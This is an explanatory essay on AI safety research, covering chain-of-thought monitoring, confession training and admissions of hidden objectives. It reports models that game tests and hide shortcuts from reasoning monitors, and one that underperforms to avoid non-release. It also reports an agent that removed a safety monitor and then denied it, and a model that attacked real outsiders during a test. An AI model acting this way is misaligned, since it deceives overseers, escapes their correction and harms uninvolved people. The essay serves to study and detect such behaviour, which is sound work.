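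### Training can make the reasoning less informative

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7B Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole that counted any negative number as correct. Part of the reward depended on a monitor that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting the loophole. In other experiments, reasoning became misleading without any such pressure.

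To counteract this, the researchers added a reward for reasoning that predicts the output. The model writes 16 chains of reasoning for each prompt. For an output o that followed chain z, the reward is based on

log π(o | z, x) − log (average of π(o | z′, x) over the 16 chains z′)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and an average of 0.1 over all 16, the difference is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The maximum is 4 bits, because the average includes the output's own chain. The extra reward made the model cheat less and its reasoning more transparent.

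This reward resembles the early scores for rationales. A model could in principle earn it by copying the output into its reasoning, which would again be label leakage. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge the risk but didn't see it happen. They suggest that copying is difficult because the output isn't yet settled when the model writes its reasoning. Such a leak wouldn't be a fault for monitoring, because a statement like "I will return the expected test results" gives exactly the information needed, even though it explains little.

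Google has described how the opposite can happen by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), analyses a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

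Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 20% of its attempts throughout training, and never mentions one it didn't take. For a reader who knows only the 20% rate, the reasoning provides 0.57 bits of information about whether the model took a shortcut at the start of training, and 0.36 bits at the end. When the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that the model took one anyway rises from 3% to 8% over training. A reader who judged the model by its reasoning alone would think it was improving, because the reasoning mentions fewer shortcuts even though the model takes just as many.

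In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only two runs. Google identified the shortcuts from features of the solutions, so someone who knew what to look for could have found these ones without the reasoning. The loss is more serious for shortcuts that leave no visible trace in the solution, which the figures don't cover.

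OpenAI's results fit this explanation. The company says it avoids putting strong pressure directly on the reasoning, and it found no substantial decline in how informative the reasoning was during two large reinforcement-learning runs. So a model's reasoning can be informative at one stage of training and less so at the next, and a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

### Reasons before a verdict

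A language model that grades other models' answers may judge more accurately if it writes its reasons first. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The models were about 10 percentage points more accurate when they reasoned first.

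That gain may come mainly from the reasons improving the judge's verdict, so it doesn't show that a reader should study them. A reader who has the verdict may already have most of the benefit. Measuring what the reasons add would require a comparison with the verdict alone.

Writing reasons can also remove information from a judge's score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, look at the probability a judge gives to each possible score, as well as the score it writes. Suppose a judge that writes no reasons gives one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another a 7 with probability 0.8 and an 8 with probability 0.2. Both responses get a 7 if the judge writes only the most likely score. But the average scores are 7.4 and 7.2, so the probabilities show a slight preference for the first response.

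If the judge writes its reasons first, they may push the probability of a 7 close to 1 for both responses, and the preference disappears. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning often narrowed the spread of scores in this way and made the judgments worse. Kumaran's experiments showed the same problem with token-probability confidence in reasoning models.

The two findings are compatible, because a judge's most likely verdict can become more accurate while its probabilities become less informative. Asking the judge for reasons may therefore help a user who takes only the verdict but hurt one who averages over the probabilities. The second user could also have the judge write several sets of reasons and average the resulting scores. This would restore some of the spread in the scores, since different reasons can lead to different scores, but it requires a full run of the judge for each set.

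## Does a separate admission reveal faults that the answer hides?

A model can also report on its own conduct after answering. These reports mostly cover broken instructions and shortcuts, whereas the critiques discussed earlier covered wrong answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to write such reports, which the company calls confessions.

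### How a confession works

After the model has answered, the developer sends it a message asking for a report on that answer. The report has three parts:

1. a list of the instructions and aims, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
2. an assessment of whether the answer met each of them
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

During training, one reward depends on the answer and a separate one depends on the honesty of the report. Neither reward affects the other, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps any reward it earned by cheating and earns another for the admission.

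In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look correct. Its confession reported that the letter had not kept to the word counts. A simple program could have found this fault, but most instructions are harder to check than a word count.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions and tested it on tasks designed to provoke faults such as cheating, scheming, breaking instructions and making up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases.

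### Four outcomes

The model either complied or didn't, and either admitted a fault or didn't. Suppose 1,000 answers turned out as follows. The 4.4% is OpenAI's figure, and the other numbers are hypothetical.

| | Admitted a fault | Admitted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | 256 | 44 |
| Complied | 35 | 665 |

The 44 missed admissions are 4.4% of all answers but 15% of the 300 violations. In general,

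overall miss rate = violation rate × share of violations that the model doesn't admit

An overall miss rate of 4.4% would mean that the confessions missed 9% of violations if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and every violation if it broke them in only 4.4%. OpenAI's pages don't report the violation rate, so readers can't tell what share of its violations the model confessed. The pages also don't report the rate of false admissions, which is 5% of compliant answers in this example.

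Real data show how much the two miss rates can differ. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests. They also said they would accept the task when all tests passed. A model counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one. Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol (one of the seven) then judged whether each model's ordinary report to the user, written without confession training, clearly explained the conflict.

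| Model | Runs | Cheated | Cheated without a clear explanation, share of all runs | Share of cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 120 | 103 | 70% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 120 | 78 | 46% | 71% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 120 | 83 | 44% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 120 | 83 | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 240 | 0 | 0% | – |

Kimi and Qwen cheated equally often, but Kimi admitted it far more often. The Claude models never cheated, so their overall miss rate is zero, and the experiment can't show whether they would have admitted cheating. Because the overall miss rate can fall when a model cheats less or when it admits cheating more often, developers need to know which of the two changed.

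### What an admission adds

The first baseline for a confession is the rate of misconduct. In the example with 300 violations, a reader who knows that rate has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer broke an instruction. The confession removes 0.49 bits, which is a lot by the standards of this subject. But suppose the model had broken instructions in only 5% of cases, and still failed to confess a violation in 4.4% of all cases and falsely confessed in 5% of compliant ones. It would then have admitted 6 of its 50 violations, and the confession would remove only 0.003 bits. OpenAI's headline figure is compatible with either case.

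The second baseline is a separate grader that reads the same transcript. Suppose the grader finds 240 of the 300 violations and the model admits 256. These totals alone don't determine how many violations the confessions reveal that the grader missed. The number could be as low as 16, if the model admits everything the grader found, or as high as 60, if it admits everything the grader missed.

OpenAI's pages do not report what a confession adds to such a grader. The company did compare the model with a control trained in the same way but without confessions, which can show what the confession training changes. In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made the model much more likely, when it had misbehaved, to state that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour.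 Even before training, it rarely admitted to misbehaviour that hadn't occurred.

Barak and colleagues came closest to the second baseline when they took the monitors from the previous section, which read a model's reasoning, and gave them a confession instead of the reasoning or in addition to it. In many cases a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the reasoning, though in some cases confessions improved the score. Many of these comparisons are not a fair test of confessions, because they check whether a hint influenced the answer, which a report on broken instructions needn't mention. The evidence so far shows that training makes models more forthcoming, but not how much a developer who already has a good grader would learn from the confessions.

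### Is honesty the easiest course?

A model that can learn to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because confessing honestly is the easier way to earn the reward.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance. A model trained to maximise reward will cheat. Suppose also that if the model denies cheating in its confession, it has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Admitting it is then the better choice if the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. The judge probably will, because the model can point to the lines where it cheated, and checking one named fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

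OpenAI tested this argument with the word-count task. A weak judge that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate during training, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its violations. This is good evidence that an imperfect judge can still train honest confessions. The confessions probably also gave the judge useful information, since it could more easily confirm a wrong count that the model had pointed out.

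The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to find. A judge can easily check an admission that names the fault, but it has to search the whole answer to check a report that nothing is wrong, which is as hard as grading the answer. Suppose the judge overlooks a subtle fault 99% of the time and misunderstands an honest explanation of it 10% of the time. The model then earns the reward more often by staying silent about the fault (99%) than by explaining it (90%). A model could also admit a trivial slip and leave out the serious fault.

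One remedy is to punish concealment more heavily than honesty is rewarded. With a reward of 1 for an accepted report and a penalty of L for a concealed fault that the judge discovers, honesty pays if

0.90 > 0.99 − 0.01 × L

so L must be more than 9. The remedy depends on the judge finding the fault at least occasionally, and the required penalty grows as that becomes rarer. Developers could also plant faults they already know about and reward the model for reporting them, but this works only if the model is equally honest about faults that nobody planted.

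Confessions would be most useful for faults that graders miss, but this training gives the weakest incentive to be honest about those faults. The word-count experiment doesn't address this problem, because anyone can find the fault by counting the words.

### Learning to admit small mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a simpler method to train GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes in *Spilling the Beans*. They took 385 school-level questions and showed each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The training contained nothing about secret aims.

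The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as sending the user a suspicious link, and told it to keep the objective secret. Afterwards they asked whether it had goals beyond helping the user. Before training, the model always denied it. After training, it admitted the hidden objective almost every time (F1 0.98). It falsely admitted to a hidden objective in 0% to 1% of the runs that didn't have one. Training didn't significantly change how often it completed the hidden objective.

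Unlike OpenAI's pages, this study reports false admissions and compares the admissions with an outside monitor, which detected almost none of the hidden objectives. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which such a monitor would struggle, so the comparison favours the admissions. Each hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so anyone who could read them would learn nothing from the admission. The admissions also didn't show whether the model had achieved the objective.

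Another experiment in the study comes closer to separating the model's own knowledge from what is in the transcript. The original GPT-4.1 performed the tasks, and the trained version then answered the questions about them. The trained version detected hidden objectives almost as well as when it had done the tasks itself, but it recovered fewer of their details. A second model that read the same instructions and transcript therefore had most of what it needed to detect them. This second model was a retrained copy of the first, so an unrelated grader might not do as well. Barak and colleagues leave open whether confessions are more accurate about a model's own transcripts than about another model's.

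Admitting a hidden objective meant breaking an instruction to keep it secret, so the training may have increased admissions partly by making the model less obedient, not just more honest. In a separate test, the model followed its developer's instructions over a conflicting user request in 61% of cases after the training, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think lower obedience contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

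*Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses such side effects by training the honest reporter as a small add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work. The training therefore can't change the main answers, whereas confessions and the method of Li and colleagues train the same weights that produce them.

### Errors that the model doesn't recognise

An honest model can report only what it believes is a fault. If it mistakenly believes that James Monroe was the third president, it can truthfully report that it answered as well as it could. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions happened because ambiguous instructions confused the model or it hadn't noticed its mistake.

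Li and colleagues tested how a model's beliefs affect the training. They used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. They first trained it to call these answers false and the correct answers true. This matched the answer key but contradicted what the model apparently believed, and most of the later honesty about hidden objectives disappeared. When they instead trained it to call its own wrong answers true, much of the honesty returned, even though the model was learning to endorse false statements. The training therefore seems to teach a model to report what it believes, which helps reveal deliberate faults but not sincere errors.

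A model may also identify what it did without classing it as a fault. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the reasoning in 97% of the 467 cheating runs identified the conflict between the test and the specification, but only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. Some models treated the tests as "the source of truth", an interpretation the original instructions allowed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence stating that the specification took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the model left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict.

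Admissions can also leave out the motive. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had read that developers wouldn't release a model that scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to do badly. Confession training made it less likely to make a full admission. In most of the cases without a full admission, it admitted to giving wrong answers but not to trying to stay below the limit. A developer who had marked the test would already know the answers were wrong, so only the motive would have been new information.

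### False denials

A model may deny a fault even when its own reasoning describes it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide some behaviour and deny it when asked. One had learned to assume that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. Its reasoning stated both the assumption and the plan to deny it.

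A second model that read this reasoning distinguished lies from honest answers with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. Methods based on internal activations or token probabilities scored between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. The comparison favours the second model because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the tested models held the hidden beliefs. They also warn that even an honest model might not be aware enough of a harmful goal to report it.

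ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports a false denial that OpenAI described in October 2026, from its own work. An agent moving a program to a new system removed a safety monitor, then told the user that it hadn't. It had considered whether to keep the monitor but took routine coding instructions as permission to remove it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. A user who relied on the agent's word would have been worse off than one who checked the program instead. The denial came in a message to the user, so it isn't evidence about trained confessions. One case also can't show how common such denials are.

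The UK AI Security Institute found a different gap, between what models say about an attack and whether they carry it out. During one of the institute's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation and added more and more evidence that the target was a real outsider. In some runs the model continued the task, and in others the researchers asked it about the target and the limits of the test. With more evidence, it answered more often that an attack would cause real harm and was not allowed, but it attacked just as often when it continued the task. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people.

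The separate answers can help someone judge whether an attack would be harmful, which the model's actions didn't reveal. But they couldn't help anyone predict whether Mythos 5 would attack, because it attacked in every run of this experiment. Ozer and Nti found a similar gap between GPT-5.6's answers to hypothetical questions and its behavior. The model rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas they described to it, then cheated in 86% of the programming tasks.

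The wording of the question also mattered. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the target was a real person, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models.
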